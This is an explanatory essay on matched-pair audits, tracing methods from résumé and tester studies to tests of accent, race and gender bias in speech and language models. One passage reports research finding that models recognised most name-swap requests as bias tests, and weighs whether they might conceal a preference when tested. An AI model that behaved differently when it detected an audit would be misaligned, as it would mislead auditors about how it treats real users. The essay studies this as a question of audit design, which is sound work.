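# Matched-pair audits and voice conversion as tests of accent and gender bias in speech models

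## Discrimination audits, voices and speech models

A matched-pair audit tests for discrimination by presenting a decision-maker with two cases that differ in only one attribute, such as race or sex, and comparing the responses. The attribute is usually a protected one, meaning that law or ethics forbids unequal treatment based on it. Social scientists have run these audits on employers, landlords and car dealers since the 1960s. Researchers now run a version of them on speech models, which are language models that take audio directly as input and so receive a speaker's voice along with the words.

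In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) generated everyday questions, some about renting a home, in twelve synthetic voices, one male-sounding and one female-sounding for each of six accents. They gave every recording to three speech models, keeping the wording of each question the same across voices. The researchers wanted to know whether the models would answer some voices fully and others vaguely, as a letting agent might with different callers.

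Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues call it a quality-of-service disparity when one group of speakers gets more useless answers than another. One participant in the accompanying user study complained about such an answer, which asked for a utility bill from an address the user had not yet moved to. They use the term content-level bias only for coherent answers whose content differs between groups, for instance when one group gets stereotyped advice. Content-level bias is harder to detect automatically, because each answer may look sensible until someone compares it with the other eleven.

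### In-person testers and written applications

Bertrand and Duflo (2016), in *Field Experiments on Discrimination*, define discrimination as treating members of a minority less favourably than members of the majority who are otherwise identical and in similar circumstances. Statistics on wages or rents cannot establish that people are otherwise identical, because an employer sees things about an applicant that no dataset records, and these may explain a gap that remains after the researcher's controls. Asking people directly whether they discriminate does not work well either. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, points out that after civil rights law banned open discrimination in the United States, people who still discriminated had good reason to hide it, and some may not have been aware they were doing it.

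The in-person audit avoids this problem by observing what people do. Researchers recruit testers who are alike in every relevant respect but one, train them to behave alike, and send them to the same employer or landlord. W. W. Daniel used the method in a British study published in 1968 because he doubted that interviews would give an accurate picture. His testers, usually in groups of a white English person, a white immigrant and a Black person, sought housing, jobs and services, and met consistent discrimination against the Black and immigrant testers. In a later American example that Bertrand and Duflo describe, 38 testers followed one script to bargain for 306 new cars at 153 Chicago-area dealerships. Dealers quoted white men lower prices than they quoted white women or Black testers of either sex.

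Critics have always doubted that two people can be made equivalent. Researchers matched testers on height, weight, age, dress and even dialect, and trained them for days, but an employer may still react to a difference that nobody thought to match. Testers also know what the study is about. In one large American programme, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. Testers who expect to be treated badly may unintentionally behave in ways that cause it, and they have little incentive to avoid this because they do not actually want the job or the car.

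For these reasons many researchers moved to the correspondence audit, which sends fictitious written applications or enquiries that are alike except for a signal of group membership, often a name. According to Gaddis, the first one took place in Britain in 1969, when Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke posted 256 applications for 128 white-collar jobs and worried about differences as small as the handwriting. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 study, which used nearly 5,000 résumés, made the method popular among economists. The researcher controls everything the employer sees, there is no tester whose beliefs about the study could affect the results, and each additional application costs very little. But most correspondence audits stop at an invitation to interview, whereas in-person testers can collect real job offers. In a study of 65 Philadelphia restaurants that used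 such testers, eleven of the thirteen offers from expensive restaurants went to men.

A written application also has no voice, but Gaddis counts telephone audits that play recorded messages as correspondence audits. Tests of speech models belong in the same class because the researcher finishes the recording before the test starts and can submit it as often as the budget allows. However, the designers of in-person audits matched their testers on dialect to keep it out of the comparison, while tests of speech models examine the effect of how a person speaks. Synthetic recordings may also not be as strictly comparable as written applications, since a voice carries a lot of information at once.

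### What a spoken sentence carries

Suppose someone telephones a landlord and asks, "Is the flat still free?" The words are what a correct transcript would contain, so saying "house" instead of "flat" would change them. Timbre is the sound quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's at the same pitch and loudness, and it helps people recognise a friend from a single "hello". Pitch is how high or low the voice sounds, and women's voices are on average higher than men's. Prosody is the rhythm, stress, pace and melody of speech. A rising melody turns "You have a flat" into a question.

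An accent is a systematic way of pronouncing a language, associated with a region, class, ethnicity or first language. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) give the example of "test" pronounced as "tes'", which is common in African American English and also occurs in other varieties. A dialect differs from other varieties in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. They give the example of "She happy", which would be "She is happy" in mainstream American English.

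These parts overlap. Melody is pitch changing over time, and an accent has its own rhythm. Gender presentation, the gender that listeners attribute to a voice whatever the speaker's own identity, depends on both pitch and timbre. A test that gives every voice the same script can vary accent but not the grammar that also distinguishes dialects, because a change in grammar can change the words, as when "She is happy" becomes "She happy".

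Researchers can produce voices with three techniques. Voice conversion makes a recording sound as if another person had spoken it, while keeping the words and usually much of the original delivery. Accent conversion changes the pronunciation and prosody while trying to keep the speaker's timbre. Voice cloning generates new speech from text in a voice copied from a short sample. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used cloning to turn short recordings of an American, a British and an Indian speaker into 400 spoken questions in each accent. The twelve voices that asked about renting were also clones. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues reserved voice conversion for their user study, in which people spoke a question aloud and then experienced the exchange in somebody else's voice.

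### Cascaded systems and speech models

How much of this reaches the language model depends on the system's design. A cascaded system first transcribes the speech and then passes only the text to a language model. If a man from Delhi and a woman from Boston ask the same question about a flat, and the transcriber gets every word right, the language model receives identical text. Its answers may still vary because such models pick words partly at random, but it has no other basis for answering the two differently. When speakers use the same words, their voices can affect the answer only through transcription errors.

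In a speech model, an encoder converts sound into a series of numerical representations, which the language model uses directly, without a transcript. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues explain in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) that pitch, timbre, intonation and accent therefore remain available to the model, along with the clues they carry to the speaker's gender, age, ethnicity and social background. This design is faster, avoids transcription errors and preserves emphasis, which often matters to what a speaker means. But a model can also get every word right and still give a different answer because of the voice.

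*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer et al., 2026) checked both halves of that claim on the same three models and twelve voices. Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker's gender correctly 98.3% of the time, and it could not have done so from the scripts, which were identical for men and women. For Qwen3-Omni and a second model, OmniVinci, the word error rate (the number of wrongly inserted, deleted or substituted words as a share of the words in the correct transcript) stayed between 5.8% and 9.1% in all six accents. The helpfulness of the two models' answers, as scored by another language model, still varied somewhat with accent. For Qwen3-Omni the spread was only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, which is too small to support strong conclusions, but unequal transcription seems an unlikely explanation for it.

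The third model, LFM2-Audio, had error rates ranging from 15.1% for Southern British English to 116.2% for Indian English (inserted words count as errors, so the figure can exceed 100%), partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it as instructed. These error rates make it hard to tell whether a poor answer reflects the voice or a failure to make out the words.

A speech model may not use the voice information it receives. Liu and Mitra (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, had male and female voices read passages with stereotypically masculine, neutral or feminine content, and asked five models for the speaker's gender. All five based their answers on the content rather than the voice. A speech model's design makes it possible for the model to react to a voice, but testing is needed to establish whether it does.

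### Racial gaps in speech recognition

Research on bias in speech technology began with transcription. The best-known result came in 2020, when Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. As *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts, the gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. Koenecke's team traced the gap to the acoustic models, the components that match sounds to units of speech.

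Error rates have fallen a lot since then, but the gap remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognition models on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model on these recordings, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. This gap is far smaller in percentage points than the one in 2020 but larger as a ratio, about three to one compared with a little under two to one, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different recordings. The exception was Whisper-large-v3, whose gap of 10.2% to 9.4% was within the margin of error, but it did badly on Indian-accented English, inserting words that nobody had said.

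*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models and more data close the remaining accent gaps, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight datasets of English accents. The gap between a standard accent and the one the systems transcribed worst shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, and on some accents a newer system did much worse than its predecessor. Most of these accents belong to people who speak English as a second language, so the result bears on race only indirectly. Mojarad and Tang tested race more directly, using 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. They found that bigger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with pronunciations like "tes'" and sentences like "She happy" did not consistently diminish.

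The gap is also wider outside the laboratory, at least where the recordings are difficult. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations between nurses and patients in home healthcare. One commercial transcriber had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. These transcripts are poor for both groups, and the difference will carry over to the output of a language model that works from them.

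### Why the question matters now

Liu and Mitra note that models that both take in and produce speech are now used in dubbing, translation and voice agents. The rental enquiry is a realistic case, since EliseAI's *how voiceai localization drives improved leasing conversion rates* describes voice agents that the company supplies to housing operators for leasing. Demand seems likely to grow. In a survey of 1,000 people in the United States by Holtermann and colleagues, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them, though people don't always do what they say they would. In the same survey, 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred personal attributes such as gender or ethnicity and shaped its answers accordingly. They would have trouble acting on that preference, because a caller hears only the answer given to their own voice and never learns what a caller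 with a different voice would have been told.

An auditor can collect all twelve, but then has to interpret them. When two recordings differ only in voice, a difference in the answers can have several causes. The model may have misrecognized words spoken in one accent, responded to the gender it inferred, or picked up a quirk of a particular speaker or of the software that generated the voice.

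## What a matched pair measures

An auditor must measure how much a model's answers to two voices differ, and check whether chance could explain the difference, before asking what caused it. Economists worked out most of this reasoning in studies of job applications.

### The average effect of a signal

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One of each kind had a distinctively Black name, and the other had a white-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got about one for every 15. A white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience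 did.

The researchers sent each employer résumés with different work histories, fonts and layouts, because an employer who saw the same career under two names would probably have become suspicious. They assigned the names at random, so the same résumé carried a Black name in some mailings and a white name in others. One employer's preference for Emily over Lakisha proves little, since Emily may have had the better résumé. Over thousands of applications, these differences in résumé quality average out, and only the names differ systematically.

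In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to each. Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which is 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants.

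After Kline and colleagues removed the variation that chance would produce, the racial gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a procedure that should wrongly include no more than about one company in a list of that length. The average gender gap was close to zero, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average over several speech models, or over several kinds of question, could hide opposite biases in the same way.

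Both experiments estimate the average difference in response that the signal causes. Write Y(A) for the response to a case when it carries signal A, and Y(B) for the response to the same case when it carries signal B. The quantity of interest is then

average effect = mean of [Y(A) − Y(B)] over all cases.

If Y is 1 for a callback and 0 for no callback, this is the difference between two callback rates. An employer who has read an application under a Black name cannot read it afresh under a white one, so researchers see only one of the two terms for each case. Random assignment lets them estimate the average of the other. The estimate includes the effect of everything the signal conveys, and a name may convey more than race. It also covers only the step the researchers observed, which here is a callback, not a job.

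### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an auditor asks a speech model 400 questions about renting, each once in voice A and once in voice B, and marks every answer good or useless.

| | Good answer in voice B | Useless answer in voice B |
|---|---|---|
| **Good answer in voice A** | 300 | 40 |
| **Useless answer in voice A** | 20 | 40 |

Voice A gets a good answer to 340 questions (85%) and voice B to 320 (80%), a gap of 5 percentage points. Only the 60 discordant pairs, in which one voice gets a good answer and the other does not, provide information about a difference. In the other 340 pairs, either both voices get a good answer or neither does.

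If the voice made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from an even one:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

Sixty fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly slightly more than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 85% with 80% as if they came from 800 unrelated questions would get a z of about 1.9, just short of the conventional cut-off of 1.96. Pairing helps because questions vary in difficulty, and each question is equally hard in both voices.

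The result is still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, which covers both a trivial difference and a serious one. The z statistic also depends on the number of discordant pairs. If voice A had done better in 120 pairs and voice B in 100, the gap would still be 5 points, but z would fall to about 1.3. An auditor with the same 15% of discordant pairs would need about 2,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 points, roughly the size that Kline and colleagues found among employers. These calculations treat the pairs as independent, although the same two speakers asked all 400 questions.

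### Equal averages, unequal spread

A gap can be statistically reliable and still not come from a preference for one group. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made this objection in 1993, and *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) formalized it. An employer calls back an applicant whose overall quality seems likely to exceed some threshold, but the résumé shows only part of that quality. The unseen part may vary more in one group than in the other, even if its average is the same in both.

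Two groups of applicants might both have overall scores that average 1 point below the threshold. In the less variable group, the standard deviation is 1, so an applicant has to be one standard deviation above average to pass, and 16% are. In the more variable group, the standard deviation is 1.5, so an applicant has to be only two thirds of a standard deviation above average, and 25% pass. If better résumés raise both averages to 1 point above the threshold, 84% of the less variable group pass, compared with 75% of the more variable group.

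The employer applied the same threshold to everyone in both cases. An audit would still find a 9-point gap, against the steadier group in the first case and in its favour in the second, depending on how good the researchers made the résumés.

Neumark showed how to correct for this if the study includes résumés of different quality. In the earlier example, both groups average 1 point below the threshold. Adding a qualification worth 1 point raises both averages to the threshold, so half of each group passes. The pass rate rises from 16% to 50% in the less variable group and from 25% to 50% in the more variable one. These increases show that the qualification is worth 1 standard deviation in the first group and 0.67 in the second, so the second group's standard deviation is 1.5 times the first's. The researcher can use that ratio to convert the original pass rates into points, find that both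 groups started 1 point below the threshold, and conclude that the employer penalised neither.

The correction assumes that employers use a threshold and that the unseen part of quality follows a normal distribution. It also assumes that at least some qualifications are worth the same number of points in both groups, which is the most doubtful assumption. If employers give less weight to a Black applicant's degree, qualifications will have less effect on Black applicants' callbacks, and the method will wrongly attribute this to a wider spread in unseen quality. A researcher who has varied several qualifications can partly check for this, because a difference in spread should weaken all their effects by the same proportion.

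Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suit the method because they sent both stronger and weaker résumés. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Employers may give Black applicants less credit for their qualifications or, as Neumark suggests, the unseen part of Black applicants' quality may vary more. His correction strengthened the evidence of discrimination. The uncorrected estimate was a penalty of about 3 percentage points. After the correction, the part of the penalty that reflects how employers value applicants was between 5.4 and 8.6 points, partly offset by the difference in variation. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference in variation was not statistically significant.

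*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to the ten existing studies with suitable data. The evidence of discrimination remained in the four housing studies, but in the six labour market studies just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Part of the reason for the difference may be that landlords in the housing studies replied positively to between 39% and 59% of enquiries from the majority group. In the threshold model, unequal spread makes the least difference when about half of the applicants pass.

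### Recognition noise in speech

For a speech model, the threshold might be how much of a question the model must make out to answer it usefully. The amount it makes out differs between recordings, and may vary more for some accents than for others. Suppose a model recognises two accents equally well on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. On easy questions, the shares of useful answers are again 84% and 75%, so speakers of the more variable accent get more useless answers. On hard questions, where the average falls below the threshold, they get fewer. Two auditors using the same voices could report opposite results because one asked about opening hours and the other about the small print of a lease. In practice the averages often differ too, as the error rates of LFM2-Audio did.

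*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel, because it places the noise in the evaluator and not in the applicants. It interprets the results of a résumé audit with a model in which employers judge minority applicants less precisely whenever they rely on subjective impressions. The audit sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements and randomly assigned credentials, including a sales internship and a set of programming and data skills. In jobs that employers can screen on verifiable criteria, each of these two credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points. In jobs that call for more judgement, neither narrowed it. The audit did not involve speech, but a system that processes speech less precisely in some accents than in others would fit the same model.

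Neumark regards a gap caused by unequal spread as an artefact of the experiment, because it appears only when the researcher draws all the résumés from a narrow range of quality. The argument is less persuasive for speech models, because recognition noise is a fault in the product, whereas an employer's uncertainty about an applicant comes from what the résumé leaves out. A tenant whose question the model misheard must repeat it or give up, whether or not the model also associates the accent with a stereotype. A measure of quality-of-service disparity should therefore include the noise.

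The difficulty of the questions still matters. Neumark and Rich point out that, in their setting, the bias would disappear if fictitious applicants had the same range of qualifications as real ones. By the same reasoning, an auditor who wants to know how much users lose should ask questions with the same range of difficulty as users' questions. Neumark's correction could then help locate the cause. An auditor might add background noise to the recordings in steps and see how quickly each accent's results deteriorate, much as Neumark compared stronger and weaker résumés. But the same noise may obscure one accent more than another, and the correction would then fail for the same reason it fails when employers discount a degree.

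### What changes when the subject is a model

Unlike an employer, a model can judge the same case twice with no record of the first time, provided the auditor starts a new session. The auditor can therefore change only the signal, without disguising the second application, and observe both Y(A) and Y(B) from the same decision-maker. Audits of models also cost less, so they can be much larger. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and planned 1,490,400 requests to five language models, which let them compare how each candidate fared under different identities.

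This precision applies only to the model tested, even after a million requests. The 83,000 applications, by contrast, went to 108 companies, so their results describe a large part of the American labour market.

A model's word choice is partly random, so the same recording may get a good answer once and a useless one the next time. An audit therefore needs a same-input baseline, which the auditor gets by submitting the identical recording twice and counting how often the two results differ. Suppose a model answers a certain question well 85% of the time in voice A and 80% of the time in voice B. Two submissions in voice A will disagree 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), and two in voice B 32% of the time, which averages 28.75%. One submission in each voice will disagree 29% of the time. The 5-point difference in good answers between the voices therefore raises the rate of disagreement only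 0.25 percentage points above the baseline.

That quarter of a point is the square of the gap (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness audits of clinical AI agents, gives the general rule and recommends printing the baseline next to every rate of disagreement. In the example with 400 questions, the two voices got different results 15% of the time, but the baseline might be nearly as high, so this doesn't show that the voice changed the outcome for 15% of callers. The signed gap of 40 against 20 is better evidence, because random variation is as likely to favour one voice as the other.

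The signed gap also has a weakness, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries that four models had written for candidates with different names. The names hardly affected the facts in the summaries, but they subtly affected the evaluative language, mostly at the extremes. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the outcomes were unstable in both directions, with no consistent penalty for a group. A test of averages can miss that instability. Finding such effects in individual cases requires submitting each version many times.

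Auditors often try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls it, to zero, and this mostly works. In *Instability Floors*, three of four models running on local machines gave consistent answers across repeated runs at temperature zero. The fourth gave inconsistent answers 2.7% of the time, and a model accessed through a provider's service did so 2.3% of the time. At a normal temperature, the variation can be as large as the effects auditors look for. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports running identical baselines twice, with eight trials per comparison on two of the three sets of questions. Average results moved by 1.1 to 2.5 points, depending on the set. An auditor with samples of that size who skipped the baseline could easily mistake chance variation for a gap like the one among American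 employers.

The order of the options in a test can change a model's answers more than random variation between runs does. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), repeating a test of social bias changed only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions, but swapping the order of the answer options changed between 38% and 73% of the choices of some base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a weaker order effect in current models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When the models ranked four job candidates, the effect of being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

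Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether models recognise an audit. They showed the models sets of four applications that were identical except for a name, and later asked what the request had been for. Answering without a list of options, the models described 89% of these requests as tests of bias or fairness. They also ranked the four applications equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the equal rankings do not necessarily mean that they were concealing a preference. When the names were hidden among applications of varying quality, the models described only 2% of the requests as bias tests. Submitting each version in its own session removes the most obvious clue, but the model is still not making a real decision. Keita and colleagues say that their own simulation has no employer, no budget and no competing applicants.

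### Fourteen language models as recruiters

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, come closest to repeating the American experiments with models in place of employers. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 Black–white pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Fourteen language models, told to act as hiring managers, each saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview. In the selected results below, a positive gap means that the model favoured white names.

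| Model | Released | Share of yes answers | Gap in points | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
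| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the fourteen models to favour white names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, though two of the nine gaps were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women and two showed no clear gap.

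The discordant pairs explain why Gemma's gap of 0.67 points is clear evidence while GPT-oss-120b's 0.16 is not. Gemma changed its answer in 547 pairs, and nearly two thirds of those changes favoured the Black name. GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 2,803 pairs, split almost evenly between the two sets of names. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as deterministic, without a same-input baseline, so we can't tell how many of the 2,803 changes the name caused. The signed gaps are more reliable because random changes would not favour one set of names so consistently.

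The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo almost equals the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among employers, but the two are only partly comparable. The model accepted 91% of applicants, while the employers contacted 24%, so a similar gap is a much smaller proportional penalty for the model's applicants. When acceptance rates are as far from 50% as 91% or 13%, unequal spread could also affect the gap, and Gao and colleagues do not correct for this.

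They suggest that successive rounds of training first reversed the bias and then reduced it. OpenAI's three small models fit that account, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to roughly zero. But a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about its whole generation, and they did not test the effect of training directly. A safer conclusion is that an audit result can become outdated, because a provider may replace a model within months. By contrast, Kline and colleagues found that a company's racial gap tended to persist over time.

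Vohra and Ravikiran also found no penalty for Black names in recent models. They compared names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. On yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error. When the models rated job applicants from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.05 points higher. This difference was not significant after correction, but it was in the same direction as most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found. The study used only twelve basic profiles in each field, so it provides less evidence about how much the result depends on the particular application.

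The direction of the bias can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. In Gao and colleagues' test of interview decisions, GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points. When Keita and colleagues asked the same model to estimate salaries as an ordinary recruiter, it gave the male version of a résumé $899 more on average. All five models they tested gave men the higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. However, the résumés differed in more than name, title and pronouns. To imitate the way people often describe men and women, the male versions included adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic". The researchers used 300 résumés to separate the effect of this descriptive wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of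 the gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

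## What it means for only one attribute to vary

Keita and colleagues could measure how much of the salary gap came from adjectives because they could change a résumé's adjectives and keep the name. Nobody can similarly separate a name from what it suggests. An employer who reads "Lakisha" may think of a Black woman, but also of a certain neighbourhood, school and income. A voice suggests at least as much. The two versions in a matched pair can therefore differ in only one word or acoustic property and still suggest many differences to whoever receives them.

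### Information equivalence and excludability

Political scientists met this problem in surveys. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested whether people in democracies are more reluctant to attack other democracies. They described a country that was developing nuclear weapons, told some respondents it was a democracy and others it was not, and asked whether they would support a preventive strike. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey explain in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018) that respondents who read "a democracy" may also conclude that the country is in Europe, and may oppose the strike for that reason.

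Write Z for the version of the text, D for the belief that the researcher wants to change (here, that the country is a democracy), B for the respondent's background beliefs and Y for the response. Information equivalence is the condition that the version of the text leaves background beliefs alone:

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent.

Excludability, also called the exclusion restriction, is the condition that Z affects Y only through D. Excludability and information equivalence usually hold or fail together, but not always. For example, if the phrase "a democracy" makes respondents think of Europe but this doesn't affect their answers, information equivalence fails while excludability still holds.

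When excludability fails, the experiment still measures the effect of the wording, but we may learn little about the belief from it. Suppose a minority name lowers a letting agent's reply rate by 6 percentage points. The agent may dislike the group, or may have nothing against it but assume that its members earn less. Or the agent may slightly prefer tenants from the group, which raises the reply rate by 2 points, but assume that they are poor, which lowers it by 8. The audit finds the same 6-point gap in all three cases. Random assignment of names dealt with the differences between résumés in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, but it does not help here, because the name prompts the extra beliefs whichever application it appears on.

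Dafoe and colleagues expect information equivalence to fail most of the time. They assume that people know roughly which attributes go together in the real world, so a signal will shift their beliefs about everything they associate with it. A language model learns from text that reflects many of the same associations, so there is little reason to expect a signal to affect it more narrowly.

Researchers can check for the problem with a placebo test, in which they ask respondents about something the attribute could not have affected, such as the continent the country is on. If the answers differ between versions, the versions are not information equivalent. Dafoe and colleagues also tried three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. Specifying details, such as the country's trade and alliances, fixed beliefs about those details and closely related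 ones, but not other beliefs. The most successful remedy was to write a story in which the attribute came about more or less by chance. This tended to reduce the imbalance in all background beliefs, though it raised other problems.

The remedies look weaker for voices. An auditor can put the caller's salary into the script, but that controls only for salary. Saying that the voice was assigned by chance could defeat the purpose. A country that became a democracy by accident is still a democracy, but if a model is told that software picked the caller's voice at random, it can no longer infer anything about the caller from the voice.

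### What names convey

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether their names signalled race. They took names from birth certificates, surveyed people about them, and dropped some, including Maurice and Jerome, that were disproportionately common among Black Americans but that respondents did not recognise as Black names. The survey showed that the remaining names signalled race, but it did not rule out that they signalled other attributes too.

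The names used in such audits probably signalled more than ethnicity. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, combined a survey about names with an audit of American state legislators. The names changed people's beliefs about socioeconomic status and migrant status as well as ethnicity. Low socioeconomic status was related to the legislators' reply rates, across racial groups and within each one. This is evidence against both excludability and information equivalence.

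The survey part covered only twelve names, all male. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. Respondents expected people with white and Asian names to have the most education and income, followed by those with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. In the one survey of five that stated the person's education, respondents still placed Black names in a lower social class than white names, although the gap was much smaller for people with an Ivy League degree. Perceived class also varied a good deal within groups. Respondents placed a few Black names above the middle class and a few white names below it, so a researcher's choice of names partly determines how much class varies along with race in an audit.

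Evidence on the other side comes from 6,951 emails sent to state legislators under 123 names in the summer of 2010. White legislators replied less often to Black and Latino names. If assumptions about income, voting or party explained this, they should also have affected replies within each group. For example, white names typical of richer people should have received more replies than other white names. Researchers tested this with the voter records of almost 9.3 million people who shared the first names. None of 15 correlations between these characteristics and the reply rates was statistically significant. On average, a characteristic explained about 1% of the variation in reply rates, compared with 11% for race. This suggests that the names signalled more than race, so information equivalence failed, but that the other signals didn't affect replies, so excludability held.

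The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Voter records show what people called DeAndre earn, but a legislator acts on what he thinks they earn, and Crabtree and colleagues point out that Americans are often wrong about this. Landgrave and Weller measured these perceptions directly, but for few names. Whether excludability holds may also depend on the decision. A landlord has more reason than a legislator to care about a stranger's income, so it would be risky to assume that it holds for enquiries about flats because it seemed to hold for letters to politicians.

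The discussion so far treats beliefs about class as a confound. Dafoe and colleagues define a background feature as one that the attribute does not affect. A country's location clearly qualifies, because it came before the country's system of government. A person's income may not qualify, because it did not come before their race and may partly result from how other people have treated them because of their race. If assuming that an applicant is poor is part of what it means for an employer to see them as Black, then an employer who acts on that assumption is doing what the audit was designed to detect. Deciding whether beliefs about class are a confound therefore requires an account of what an audit varies.

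### What the decision-maker perceives

Two altered recordings help to compare the accounts. In the pitch case, a man asks whether a flat is still available, and software raises the pitch of his voice until listeners hear a woman. In the vowel case, a man from Leeds asks the same question, and software shifts his vowels towards those of Nigerian English. Suppose that, over many questions, a speech model gives fewer useful answers to each altered voice than to the original, and that the difference is larger than chance would explain.

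Many statisticians count something as a cause only if a researcher could, at least in principle, change it in a person without changing that person's past. Race fails this test because nobody can change an applicant's race on the morning of an interview. An applicant who had been of another race since birth would probably have attended different schools and held different jobs, so there would be little left to hold fixed.

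Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid this problem by studying the decision-maker instead of the applicant. A decision-maker forms a perception of an applicant's race at a particular moment. A researcher can change that perception, for instance by changing a name, and hold fixed whatever happened before that moment, including the applicant's education. The resulting difference in decisions is the causal effect of perceived race.

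Greiner acknowledged in *Timing Is Everything*, a 2007 blog post, that this method includes a moral judgement. It works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events. We usually don't hold an employer responsible for some applicants having gone to worse schools. But if a university spends less on women's sport because its female students are less interested, we may not want to excuse it, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped their interests.

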